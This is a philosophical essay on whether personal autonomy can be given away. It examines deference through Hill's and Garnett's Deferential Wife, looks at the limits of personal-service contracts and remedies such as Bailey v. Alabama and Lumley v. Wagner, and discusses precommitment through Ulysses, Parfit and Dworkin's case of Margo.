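Marek doesn't need to reopen the question every year. A monk who examined his vocation each morning would have trouble living as a monk. He is still acting on his own judgement if he has obeyed contentedly for 26 years and would reconsider after losing his faith. He would no longer be doing so if he lost his faith and kept obeying only because he had once decided to. But if he stayed because he concluded that keeping a solemn promise mattered more to him than belief, he would be making a new decision, even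 though his behaviour would look the same.

Ronald Dworkin also held that people must endorse their lives in order to benefit from them, which supports the demand for renewal. This view is harder to apply when people change their minds. If Marek is glad of his life until he is 60 and then decides that he wasted it, it is unclear which judgement counts. The later one draws on more experience, but he may be ill or bitter. This matters less when he is deciding what to do next, because only his present judgement can guide him. Dementia is a separate problem, since a person who has it may be unable to renew any decision, even if she remains the same person, as Ronald Dworkin believed in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*.

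Renewed consent is harder to assess after long deference. By 50, Marek has probably learned from the abbot how to tell a good life from a bad one. When he asks himself whether to go on obeying, he applies the abbot's standards, and it would be surprising if he decided to leave. Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence helps in judging his consent. An abbot who lets the monks read what they like, talk to people who have left and spend some months away gives Marek a real chance of reaching a different answer. If the abbot forbids all this, Marek's renewed consent is little evidence of what he would think for himself.

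Ronald Dworkin's principle therefore permits a lifetime of deference, but not a promise at 24 never to reconsider. This is close to Kuflik's position, but Kuflik's argument was most convincing when other people could demand an explanation, as Nadia's patients could. Ronald Dworkin's principle gives Marek a reason to keep his obedience under review even if it affects nobody but him.

### The Deferential Wife

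In 1973 the American philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman whom philosophers have used ever since to test theories of autonomy. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he feels like it. She moves to another city for his career and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She is happy and proud to serve him, and she does not do it merely out of love, or in return for getting her way in other matters. She seldom forms interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

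In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett also assumes that nobody threatens the deferential woman and that she isn't making the best of bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many women accept unequal marriages for money or social standing. But their problem is the situation they face, as it is for someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Garnett wants to know whether anything is missing from the autonomy of a woman who would choose to defer even if she had excellent alternatives.

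On Gerald Dworkin's account, the devoted wife can be autonomous as long as she can ask herself whether she wants her husband's wishes to move her as they do. Even if she has few values of her own, she can judge by her ideal of a good wife, which is itself a value and may be her deepest. Most people acquire their values from their parents, much as she did if hers taught her that women exist to serve men. A condition strict enough to disqualify her devotion because of her upbringing would therefore probably disqualify other people's honesty as well.

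Ronald Dworkin's principles lead to a more divided answer. If she has concluded that serving her husband is the best way for her to live, her deference is her own decision. But if she thinks his life matters more than hers, she denies that the success of her own life is equally important. Hill's criticism was similar. He thought her servile because she doesn't understand or properly value her own moral rights. Another wife might behave in exactly the same way but regard herself as her husband's equal and believe that God has called her to obey him. Neither criticism applies to her.

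### Being ready to answer, and being free to leave

The philosopher Andrea Westlund argued in 2003 that autonomous people must be ready to answer for their commitments when somebody challenges them. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up her job to move, and she says that her husband wanted to go. The friend then asks why that should settle it, and whether she would want her daughter to live like this. One woman tries to answer, perhaps with a religious argument that her friend finds unconvincing. Another only repeats that he wanted to go, and doesn't see what else there is to discuss. On Westlund's view, only the first woman could be autonomous.

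This requirement is still content-neutral, because it doesn't matter what the commitments are or whether the friend accepts the answers. It also improves on a bare capacity to reflect, which is hard to detect in someone who never uses it. Garnett doubts that it identifies what the wife lacks. Some deferential people understand what they are doing and could defend it at length, but they still do whatever the other person wants. He treats evasive or parroted answers as a common symptom of deference, because people often feel pressure to hide it, even from themselves. Westlund could reply that a woman who openly defends her deference has taken responsibility for it, and that this is a large part of governing oneself, and I would accept that reply.

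Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), looked instead at a person's actual social position. She held that autonomy requires real control over one's life, including protection against arbitrary interference by others. Garnett describes two of her cases as mirror images. The "Taliban Woman" has almost no control over her life and approves of this, and Oshana says she isn't autonomous. The "Would-be Surrendered Woman" has control but rejects it, and Oshana says she is autonomous. On this account, being autonomous means actually governing one's life, whether or not one wants to.

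On Oshana's view, the trouble with Ana's contract is that a master can have her brought back, so she has lost her autonomy, however gladly she signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that theorists who deny autonomy to people who freely put themselves under another's command may be reserving the word for ways of life they approve of. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, considers the usual contrast between content-neutral and substantive accounts confused. He argues that in liberal societies the real question is whether reasonable people could accept the values that an account of autonomy implies. Reasonable people who disagree about obedience might still agree that an autonomous person must be able to leave, so at least that part of Oshana's view seems to meet that standard.

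But the Deferential Wife, as Garnett imagines her, can leave. Her husband could not stop her if she refused him tomorrow, and he might not even object. If she lacks autonomy, the reason must lie in her attitude to him.

### Deferring to a person's will

Garnett begins with a dilemma. If autonomy means rule by one's true self, the wife may well have it, because people vary so much that almost any value, including devotion to a husband, can belong to somebody's true self. A theorist who says instead that she lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken has to explain why governing oneself badly isn't governing oneself, even though countries often govern themselves badly.

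Garnett responds by treating self-rule as the absence of rule by others. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat the fact that another person wants something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about. A robber's victim is in a similar position. She has a strong reason to hand over her money if the robber wants it, and she would have an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he wanted that. The wife relates to her husband's wishes in this way without any threat, and Garnett concludes that she has put herself under his rule.

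Deference to an expert looks similar, since a patient may take whatever his doctor prescribes, but Garnett uses an example to distinguish the two. A doctor strongly recommends medicine X. While she is away from her desk, the patient sees an email on her screen revealing that she has a vendetta against him. She wants him to take X because it will harm him, and she judges that medicine Y would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take Y, acting on her judgement but against her will. In the opposite case, the doctor says that X is best for him but that she would very much like him to take Y. If he takes Y for that reason, he is deferring to her will, and her medical training is irrelevant.

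Love is also different, because people who love somebody try to serve that person's interests. Garnett imagines an elderly father who wants to move in with his daughter, although he needs so much care that he would be better off in a home. A daughter acting purely out of obedience would take him in, while one acting only out of love would refuse, though she would give weight to how much the refusal would hurt him. By this test, the husband who books a holiday in the mountains because his wife prefers them need not be deferring in Garnett's sense, since he may just want her to enjoy herself.

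A wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own, but refuses to buy his cigarettes, therefore keeps her autonomy on this account. Garnett thinks her marriage troubles people because it is unjust, since both spouses look after the husband's interests and nobody looks after hers. If he were equally devoted to her, few people would object. Practical deference can't be mutual in this way, because if each of them wanted only what the other wanted, neither could want anything in particular.

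The distinction also shows that Lena's promise to her brother was ambiguous. If she trusts his taste, she will stop wearing the yellow coat once she learns that he picked it as a joke. If she keeps wearing it because he wants her to, she has put herself under his will. Until then, nobody can tell from her clothes which is true, perhaps not even Lena. Garnett describes a woman who only seems to obey her husband. She has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a traditional marriage, so she marries a man who expects all this of his wife. If he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband.

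### A ghost-written life

Garnett doesn't deny that the wife may have chosen her marriage freely. Like Feinberg, he separates choosing a life autonomously from living autonomously afterwards. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Clare Chambers, he says that the wife has second-order autonomy, because it is up to her whether she defers, but lacks first-order autonomy, because her husband decides what she does when she defers. Like the wife, a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier and now can't leave her post is "autonomously nonautonomous".

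Garnett then asks how far such a person is the author of her own life, a question that Raz mentioned in a footnote and left open. He imagines a young man who dreams of becoming an architect. His father tells him to take over the family farm, and he does so because he believes that sons should defer to their parents. He never thinks that he decided wrongly, but he often imagines life as an architect. Garnett thinks the son is more the author of his life than if his father had forced him onto the farm at gunpoint, but less than if he had picked his own career. He calls such a life "ghost-written" and compares the son to a novelist who chooses to write a book to somebody else's plot. She could drop the plot at any time, but she is less fully the author than if she had made it up.

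He concludes that other people may owe the wife's choice the respect they owe any autonomous choice, but that her life lacks something good, even if it may be better on the whole than many independent lives. In his view, parents who raise their daughters to obey men harm them and usually wrong them, because someone who wants to be ruled can't have a fully self-authored life. If she finds a ruler, he directs her, and if she doesn't, she fails to live the life she wants.

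Garnett has described a loss that comes with deferring, but people may accept losses, so none of this makes autonomy inalienable. In a footnote, he raises a doubt that matters more for rights. Suppose the wife asked a clinic for euthanasia and said her main reason was that her husband wanted it. The staff might well doubt that her consent was valid. If consent requires first-order autonomy, as Garnett suggests, somebody who deferred in everything might lose the power to waive her most important rights. The clinic would then have a reason to refuse her request, even if she had chosen autonomously to be a deferential wife.

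### What a content-neutral theorist can say in reply

A follower of Gerald Dworkin can accept everything in Garnett's description and still deny that the husband rules his wife. His wishes have force only because she gives them force, and she could stop at any time. The robber's victim has no such power and would be glad to be rid of the reason the robber gave her. On this view, the wife has made doing what her husband wants her project, as another woman might devote herself to carpentry.

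Garnett can answer that wood doesn't want anything. A carpenter has to adapt to her materials, but nobody else decides what she will make next. This difference is real, but following another person's will may not amount to a loss of self-rule. A surgeon respects a patient's refusal of an operation even if the operation would be good for him. She treats his will as a weighty reason apart from his interests, and nobody thinks he rules her. Garnett could point out that the surgeon does this for every patient, and only about what happens to their own bodies. The Deferential Wife gives her husband authority over her own clothes, friends and home. If that is the relevant difference, Garnett's definition should mention whose affairs are at stake as well as whose will a person follows.

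The theorist can also question the example of the would-be architect. Much of the sadness in his story comes from the dream he gave up. Suppose his brother never wanted any particular career and was pleased when their father asked him to run a second farm. It is less clear that the brother lost anything by deferring. Perhaps the architect's story is sad because he lost architecture, and autonomy has little to do with it. The comparison with novels doesn't settle this, because a writer can borrow a plot, as Shakespeare usually did, without being less of an author. Garnett would say that Shakespeare took plots because they would make good plays, not because their owners wanted him to use them, and I think he is right that this matters. A playwright who wrote whatever his patron wished would be less the author of his plays, even if he enjoyed the work.

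So the content-neutral theorist should admit that the wife's life is less self-authored, but deny that this makes her less autonomous in the sense that gives us reason to respect people's choices. Much of the disagreement is then about which of the two should be called autonomy. The remaining question is whether she has any reason to regret the loss if she doesn't care about authoring her own life. Garnett's argument that she is worse off assumes that self-authorship is part of a good human life, and someone who thinks a life goes well when it satisfies the person living it won't accept that.

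Deferring to someone's judgement may need as much attention as deferring to their will. Vice tests Gerald Dworkin's theory on Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens gives the best years of his life to Lord Darlington, whom he believes to be wise but who turns out to have been useful to the Nazis. Near the end, Stevens says that Lord Darlington at least made his own mistakes, and that he himself can't claim even that. Stevens envies a man who ruined his life by his own choices, though Varelius thought that nobody could take comfort in having done so.

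Garnett can accommodate Stevens, because he claims only that deferring to someone's will is enough to reduce autonomy, not that it is the only way to reduce it. Stevens is harder to reconcile with Gerald Dworkin's theory, because he probably had the capacity to question his service all along. He is thoughtful and articulate, and he has a developed ideal of what a great butler should be. By Ronald Dworkin's standard, he had a duty to use that capacity, and he had an obvious occasion to use it when Lord Darlington ordered him to dismiss two maids because they were Jewish. The housekeeper protested. Stevens disliked the order too, but he told her that his lordship understood such matters better than they did, and he dismissed the maids.

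## What contracts and other people's reliance can bind a person to

Stevens could have given notice at any time, as most employees can, but some people promise to stay. Suppose a singer called Mira signs a contract to perform at one theatre for two years. Before signing, she was free to sing anywhere or not at all, but now she owes the theatre her performances, and only the theatre can release her. The autonomy at stake is her right to govern her own life, since signing doesn't change her powers of judgement.

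People usually count a binding promise as a use of autonomy, because people who couldn't bind themselves would have less control over their futures. For example, a theatre won't print posters or turn away other singers for a singer who might not turn up. *Specific Performance* (Dagan and Heller, 2023) describes a contract as a plan the parties write together, which lets each enlist the other in their own projects.

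Anyone who calls autonomy inalienable has to allow for promises. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin analyses a promise as a transfer of the promisor's right to act otherwise. If she is right, people who could not transfer any right to decide could not promise to meet a friend for lunch. Those who call autonomy inalienable can therefore object only to giving up too much control, giving it up for too long, or certain ways of holding people to their word.

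Dagan and Heller reject Shiffrin's analysis because it makes breaking a contract look like taking somebody's property. They argue that contract law creates new rights to serve people's autonomy, and may limit those rights for the same reason. They cite a 2019 study by Sergio Mittlaender, who found that most people don't think it immoral to break a contract and compensate the other party. Popular opinion can't settle whether this is immoral, but it suggests that many people who sign contracts expect to keep some freedom to leave.

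Raz took a similar view. In a 1982 review of a book by the English legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, he wrote that contract law should aim to protect "the practice of undertaking voluntary obligations" and the people who rely on it, rather than to enforce promises. A father who breaks a promise to take his son to the zoo does wrong, but the practice survives without a court case. If singers could walk out on theatres without paying damages, theatres would stop booking them in advance, and singers would lose the valuable power to commit themselves to future performances. So the law has reason to make Mira pay for leaving, but not necessarily to make her sing.

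### Promises to do as one is told

Mira has also promised to sing whatever roles the director picks. The philosopher Chaim Gans worried about promises like this because someone who accepts a general duty to obey lets someone else decide her particular duties, "without retaining any control of their creation or contents". He concluded that nobody can bind themselves to obey an unjust government.

Van der Vossen (2021), in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*, replies that promises of this kind have limits built into them. If someone promises to help a friend repair a car, the promise obliges them to pass the wrench when asked, but not to buy an expensive new part. He argues that people can bind themselves even to unjust governments, but that their consent never obliges them to obey unjust laws.

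Employment law works similarly. Krawiec and Oman (2025) point out in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* that most employees have to obey only reasonable and lawful requests. Mira can bind herself to learn a new role in a week, but not to lie to a tax inspector for the theatre. If the director's requests are lawful and she has come to hate the job, these limits don't help her, and she needs another way out. The limits also don't protect people from foolish bargains. In one of van der Vossen's examples, a man who gambles away his family's savings in a casino still has to pay the bill.

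### Leaving at a price

After six months, a rival offers Mira £100,000 more than she would earn by staying. Her theatre would have to pay a replacement £30,000 extra and spend £10,000 on refunds and new programmes. A court would normally award the theatre £40,000 in expectation damages, the amount that leaves it as well off as if she had stayed. Mira would still be £60,000 better off after paying.

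If a singer breaks a contract to perform, courts in England and America will not order her to sing. They routinely make such an order, known as specific performance, when somebody refuses to hand over a house they have sold, but they refuse it for personal services. Krawiec and Oman trace the refusal to English judges of the early nineteenth century, who worried about how to supervise the work, since a judge can't easily tell whether a reluctant singer is singing badly on purpose. Judges began to speak of slavery only later, when the rule was well established.

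The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed supplied useful terms for this in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must pay the price its holder asks. Under a liability rule, they may take it and pay a price that a court sets. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even between a willing seller and buyer. Mira can sell the theatre a claim to her singing, but a liability rule protects that claim, because she can take back her freedom for £40,000. If the court ordered her to sing, a property rule would protect the claim, and she would have to buy her release at whatever price the theatre accepted. Her power to refuse to go on stage falls under an inalienability rule, because the court will disregard a clause in which she gives it up.

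Barnett (2009), in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights*, first published in 1986, explains this division by what a person can transfer. He holds that a contract binds because the parties consent to transfer alienable rights. He would therefore make specific performance the normal remedy, since a buyer should get what he bought. But a right to someone's personal services may be inalienable, in which case the only right Mira can transfer is one to money if she fails to perform.

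He suggests four grounds on which a right might be inalienable. Transferring it might conflict with duties to other people, be impossible, or breach a duty to oneself, or genuine consent to the transfer might be too rare to presume. Krawiec and Oman answer that these grounds concern a promise to obey every command, and that a job is a much smaller commitment. Their answer is weaker against the claim that the transfer is impossible, which would rule out one evening's work as well as a lifetime's. But that claim has the same weakness as Ellerman's argument, since a theatre can be entitled to Mira's obedience without owning her will.

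Dagan and Heller base the rule instead on the freedom of the later self. They argue that governing one's life includes being able to rewrite plans as well as write them. Any remedy makes rewriting harder, but damages only take some of Mira's money, whereas an order would dictate what she does each day and make her cooperate in person with somebody else's project. They consider this a difference in kind. They would apply the rule even to someone who could predict her own wishes perfectly, and their argument doesn't assume that Mira at forty is a different person from Mira at thirty.

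They find similar rules in other areas where people's commitments shape who they are. Co-owners of land can give up their right to divide it, but only for a limited period, and a marital agreement cannot penalise a spouse for starting a divorce.

They deny that the rule is paternalistic. They argue that contract law exists to serve autonomy, so parties who use it to reduce autonomy are asking for something it was never meant to provide. This resembles Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery and depends on a similar assumption. But a binding commitment might increase someone's control over their life as a whole, as Tomas's ten years with the engineering company might. To justify a rule without exceptions, they need to show that forced work nearly always takes more control from people than it gives them, and they don't.

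### When a price amounts to a bar

Suppose that Mira's contract requires her to pay £2 million if she leaves. She can save £30,000 a year, so without the rival's offer she would need 16 months to pay damages of £40,000 but almost 67 years to pay the agreed sum. She is legally free to leave in both cases, but in the second that freedom is of little practical use.

If money is all Mira can transfer, Barnett's argument doesn't by itself limit how much she can promise. In Block's example, a man can't give up control over his sneezing, but he can agree to pay a dollar each time he sneezes. Block adds that the man could also agree to let the other party kill him if he sneezes.

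Common-law courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum if it is a penalty, meaning roughly that it is out of proportion to the likely loss or to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The £2 million is fifty times the theatre's loss, so a court would probably award £40,000 instead. Dagan and Heller would let parties agree to more penalties than courts now allow. But they say a penalty that forces someone to perform should meet the same standard as an order to perform, and their rule for personal services would then exclude Mira's penalty.

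A test based on the theatre's loss doesn't always protect her freedom to leave. Suppose she is famous and withdraws just before a stadium concert, and the promoter actually loses £2 million. That sum isn't a penalty, so she owes all of it. Krawiec and Oman use a case like this to defend specific performance. They ask why a ruinous award should be acceptable when an order to work for one evening isn't, even though the award may damage the musician's plans far more.

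They are right that damages can be coercive. But an order wouldn't give Mira more freedom, because she can already avoid the damages by singing. The order only removes her option of paying. She could offer the promoter money to release her, but a promoter who stands to lose £2 million won't accept less. The difference may not matter much for a single evening, but it matters more over two years, when she might give up a great deal of money to stop working for a director she can't bear.

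Courts can also make leaving expensive by forbidding work elsewhere. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English court wouldn't order the soprano Johanna Wagner to sing for Benjamin Lumley, but it forbade her to sing for his rival. In the 1930s another English judge stopped the actress Bette Davis from making films for other studios, reasoning that she could earn a living in other ways. That reasoning is less convincing for someone with only one skill, who may have to choose between the old employer and no income.

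One could compare how long Mira would need to pay the price of leaving with how long her contract has left to run. If she has 18 months left and would need 67 years to pay, the option to pay and leave gives her no practical freedom. If she can pay within a few months, leaving is expensive but possible. The law doesn't apply this test. The test would also favour singers who spend everything they earn, so a court would have to estimate what they could reasonably save. But it would measure Mira's freedom to leave, which the theatre's loss doesn't.

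### Debts that people must work off

A very small debt can also keep someone from leaving. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, accepted an advance of $15 and agreed to work for a year at $12 a month. He left after little more than a month. Under Alabama law, leaving without repaying the advance counted as evidence that he had intended fraud from the start, and a rule of evidence barred him from testifying about his intentions. The court fined him $30 and costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he didn't pay.

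In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court ruled that an Alabama law violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude. The Court held that a state may not make one man work for another to pay a debt by punishing him as a criminal if he refuses. The employer could still sue for his money. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that if the law may use damages to give a worker a motive to keep his contract, a fine merely strengthens that motive.

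Holmes was right that damages and criminal punishment both put pressure on the worker, but they affect someone who owns nothing differently. If Bailey's employer won damages, it could seize his property, but if he had none, he could still leave. Under the Alabama law, he had to go back to the farm or do hard labour for the state. So whether a penalty effectively prevents a worker from quitting depends on what happens to people who can't pay, as well as on its size.

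If bankruptcy would cancel the debt, even owing £2 million wouldn't completely stop Mira from singing where she liked, though she would lose her savings and her credit. The singer Toni Braxton, whom Krawiec and Oman mention, filed for bankruptcy after health problems made her cancel shows in Las Vegas. Still, the threat of bankruptcy would keep many people in jobs they wanted to leave. The option of bankruptcy is therefore a reason to allow compensation for real losses, but a poor reason to allow penalties.

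One might object instead that workers like Bailey had too few options to give valid consent. Hyams (2011) argues in *When Consent Doesn't Work* that a lack of options often matters because somebody has violated the person's rights. If a man pushes you into a hole and then charges you a million pounds for a rope, your agreement to pay doesn't bind you. The explanation isn't that having few options leads to bad decisions, since a man with two poor options may be perfectly right about which is better.

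This would apply to many Alabama farm workers, because violence and unjust laws had kept them out of better jobs. It wouldn't apply to a worker made poor by drought, or to Mira. But the ban on debt bondage protects them too, so it must rest at least partly on what the contract requires of people, and not only on how they came to sign it.

### Authority that a person can always withdraw

Suppose Ana delegates the sale of her flat to an estate agent and promises not to revoke his authority for six months. After two weeks she decides to stay and revokes it. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, his authority ends when he has notice of this, whatever they agreed. She has broken her promise and may owe him for the lost commission, but he can no longer sell her home.

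If the agent signs a contract the next day with a buyer who doesn't know his authority has ended, Ana may have to go through with the sale, because she had allowed him to appear authorised. The law protects the buyer's reliance for that one sale without restoring the agent's authority.

A power given as security is an exception. Suppose Ana borrows money and authorises the lender to sell her shares if she doesn't repay it. She can't revoke this authority while she owes the money, because otherwise she could cancel the lender's protection just when he needed it. The lender isn't really her delegate, because he holds the power for his own benefit. In effect, she has given him a limited interest in her shares.

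Someone might try to use this exception to get around the ban on debt bondage. The lender could ask for irrevocable authority over where Ana works until she repays him, and call it security for the loan. That authority would have the same legal form as the power over her shares but put her in much the same position as Bailey, so the exception is safe only for powers over property.

### Atiyah on reliance

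Atiyah, whose book Raz was reviewing, thought the law paid too much attention to promises and too little to what people do because of them. In *The Rise and Fall of Freedom of Contract* (1979) and *Promises, Morals, and Law* (1981), he argued that people owe one another something mainly because they have received a benefit or led someone to rely on them. He saw a promise largely as evidence of what the parties believed they owed.

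Under Atiyah's theory, Mira owes the theatre little if she withdraws the morning after signing, before it has spent anything or turned anyone away. If it has spent £5,000 on costumes, she owes about that much. An ordinary court would award £40,000 in either case. The theory suits people who want to protect the freedom to change one's mind, since it makes Mira liable for the harm she causes and not for her promise alone.

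It is hard to say which reliance counts. A café owner might open early on Tuesdays because a choir rehearses next door. If the choir moves, she loses money, but the singers owe her nothing, because they never promised to stay. A promise seems to make the difference, and if it does, it does more than provide evidence. Raz's view accounts for this more easily, because he thought people can take on obligations just by undertaking them, whether or not anyone has yet relied on the undertaking.

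The theatre has spent only £5,000, so awarding it £40,000 needs a justification. Dagan and Heller answer that people can plan around a contract only if they have a right to expect what it promises. Lon Fuller and William Perdue gave another reason in 1936. A theatre that hires Mira stops looking for other singers and can rarely prove what it lost as a result, so paying it the value of the contract may be the simplest way to protect its reliance. A follower of Atiyah could accept this reason, at least where other good singers were available at the time.

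Courts sometimes protect reliance even without a contract. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a Nebraska man had given his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work, and she gave up her job as a bookkeeper. She had promised him nothing in return, so there was no ordinary contract, but the court still made his estate pay. American courts now call this promissory estoppel. It applies when the person making a promise should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. Courts may limit the remedy. When a Wisconsin baker sold his bakery because a supermarket chain had assured him of a franchise, the court in *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965) let him recover losses but didn't give him the franchise.

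### Whether reliance can make a handover permanent

Reliance has occasionally made a revocable permission irrevocable. In *Stoner v. Zucker* (1906), a California landowner had let other people dig an irrigation ditch across his property. The court refused to let him withdraw his permission after they had dug it at great expense. Other American courts have disagreed, saying that anyone who builds with only the owner's permission risks having that permission withdrawn.

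Lena's promise to let her brother pick her food, clothes and books raises the same question about a person. Suppose he turned down a job abroad to keep choosing for her, and three years later she wants to choose for herself. He may deserve some compensation, but it is hard to believe that she must go on wearing what he picks. Money can make up for much of his loss. And he could reasonably count on her never changing her mind only if she had already bound herself for good, so his reliance can't be what bound her.

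Reliance can affect when a person may withdraw. In the *High Trees* case (1947), a London landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats because the war had left many of them empty. The judge, Alfred Denning, thought the landlord couldn't later claim the other half for the war years, but could charge the full rent again once the flats were occupied. Later English cases generally let people return to the original terms after reasonable notice, unless the other side can no longer go back to its earlier position. Similarly, Mira shouldn't walk out in the middle of a performance, even if she is free to leave the company.

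Bone marrow donation is a harder case. Before a transplant, doctors may destroy the patient's own marrow, and the patient will probably die if the donor then withdraws. No compensation could make up for that. Donors remain legally free to withdraw, but doing so at that point without a very good reason would be a terrible wrong. Reliance can therefore make consent morally irrevocable, at least for a few days and for one definite act. This doesn't help Lena's brother, because Lena endangers nobody by choosing her own clothes again.

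### Bargains that only a firm commitment could win

All these ways out have drawbacks, including for people like Mira. Christopher Wonnell, whom Dagan and Heller discuss, argues that workers can have good reasons to bind themselves to an employer for a fixed period. An employer who knew they would stay could offer them better terms, but workers can't sell a binding promise to stay if the law won't enforce it.

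Suppose the theatre could spend £50,000 training Mira's voice, which would make her worth £30,000 more to it in each of the next three years. If she stays, it gets back £90,000. If she leaves after one year and the theatre can prove only £10,000 of damages, it gets back £40,000, including the damages, and loses £10,000. A theatre that expects this won't train her, even though both of them would be better off if she could commit to staying.

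Krawiec and Oman think this happens in practice. They say that employers who can't get a firm commitment use cruder methods, such as making some fast-food workers agree not to work for a competitor. One of their examples is Jennifer Lawrence, who was a rising actress when the producers of *The Hunger Games* cast her. Many others could have played the part in the first film, but after it succeeded, the producers needed her for the sequels.

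One proposal would let courts order people to perform a contract if it says so in plain terms, money would be an inadequate remedy, and the two sides have roughly equal bargaining power. The worker would usually need a lawyer or another expert adviser. The order might apply to a football coach or a pop star, but rarely to a schoolteacher. Telman (2025) calls the proposal's case for a limited expansion compelling.

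Mira could get much of what she wants without an order, though. The contract could require her to repay a third of the training costs for each year she doesn't serve. If she left after one year, she would owe about £33,000. Added to the £30,000 the theatre had already gained, that would make £63,000, which is more than the £50,000 it spent. The training would then be worth paying for even if she might leave, and the amount she would owe for leaving would fall every year.

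Such a clause works only for people who can repay. It wouldn't help the father in Block's example, who has only his freedom to sell. The poorest people have little to offer except their future work, so they lose the most from a ban on binding promises to work. Krawiec and Oman don't solve this, since they exclude low-paid workers and admit that this is paternalistic. But a court that enforced the father's bargain would need a way to distinguish it from Bailey's, because Bailey's employer could also say that he had paid in advance for a firm commitment.

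## Binding one's later self

Mira can ask her theatre to release her, and it might agree if she pays enough. People who want protection from their own future wishes need an arrangement that holds even when they beg for release. Philosophers call such an arrangement precommitment. It raises a problem about autonomy, meaning the right to govern one's own life, because a person may use that right on Monday to forbid what they will want on Friday.

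The usual example is Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. In *It's Good to be Autonomous*, Witmer-Rich (2011) treats this order as irrevocable consent that Ulysses gives in advance.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among philosophers in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defined binding oneself, roughly, as carrying out one decision to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The first decision must work by changing something in the outside world, and it must be easier to carry out than the second would have been without it. A man binds himself in this sense if he gives a friend his keys before his first drink so that he won't drive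 home drunk, but not if he only resolves not to drive.

### When the earlier and later selves disagree

The Sirens overwhelm Ulysses's judgement for a short time, and afterwards he is glad of the ropes. But people also predictably change their minds while thinking clearly. One common model divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. Suppose Ana can have £100 in 30 days or £150 in 37 days, and her *k* is 0.1. Today the £100 is worth 100 ÷ 4 = 25 to her and the £150 is worth 150 ÷ 4.7, or about 32, so she prefers the £150. On day 30 the £100 is worth 100 and the £150 only 150 ÷ 1.7, or about 88, so she takes the £100.

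Ana's preference switches four days before the £100 is due. If she arranges today to receive only the larger sum, she is acting on a preference she holds for most of the month, and her values needn't have changed. That is a fairly good reason to let her earlier decision stand.

Derek Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which values do change. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in a few years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as only a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her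 to consent to revoking the document.

Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit suggests the wife may feel that her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man, who is no longer there. On Parfit's view of personal identity, what matters is how strongly a person's memories, intentions and character connect them with their earlier self, and these connections can weaken.

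This helps the young man less than he hopes. If the middle-aged man is the same person, he seems entitled to change his mind. If he is in effect somebody else, it is hard to see what right the young man had to bind him. The wife may still have good reason to refuse. She may think that the peasants have a claim to the land, or that her husband has become greedy. But then she is relying on her own judgement of what is right more than on his earlier self's authority.

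Criminal courts in Britain and America usually let people withdraw consent they gave earlier. Witmer-Rich cites the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that someone who agrees on Friday to have sex on Saturday may change her mind, so Friday's agreement is no defence for a man who then forces her. English law once held that a wife irrevocably consented to sex by marrying, but the House of Lords rejected this in 1991. Apart from agreements that let lenders seize property, the law honours irrevocable consent only when the person's capacity has greatly diminished by the time the consent applies.

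The legal philosopher Douglas Husak doubts that Ulysses's earlier consent helps justify restraining him even then. He argues that if Ulysses had given no order, his crew would have been equally justified in ignoring his pleas. This is plausible when the alternative is death, but earlier consent matters more when the danger is smaller. If a man who always gambles when drunk asks a friend beforehand to keep his bank card after his third drink, she may refuse to give it back that evening, whereas a stranger who took it for the same reason would be stealing.

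### Margo and her directive

Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a real woman who had Alzheimer's disease at 54. A medical student who visited her reported that she painted the same picture every day, enjoyed mystery novels although she kept losing her place, and was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin then imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

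Ronald Dworkin thought that her autonomy requires doctors to follow the document. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying music and avoiding pain, and critical interests, which concern whether their lives are good by their own convictions.
2. The right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their character and convictions. It does not depend on their knowing best what is good for them, since we let people smoke even when they admit that it is bad for them.
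3. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her present wishes aren't an exercise of this right.
4. Her last competent decision therefore still stands, because she has made no later one to replace it. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.
5. Her critical interests survive too. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, prolonging them makes her life worse by her own standards, however much she enjoys them.

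He accepted that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo, but said that anyone who did so would be violating her autonomy.

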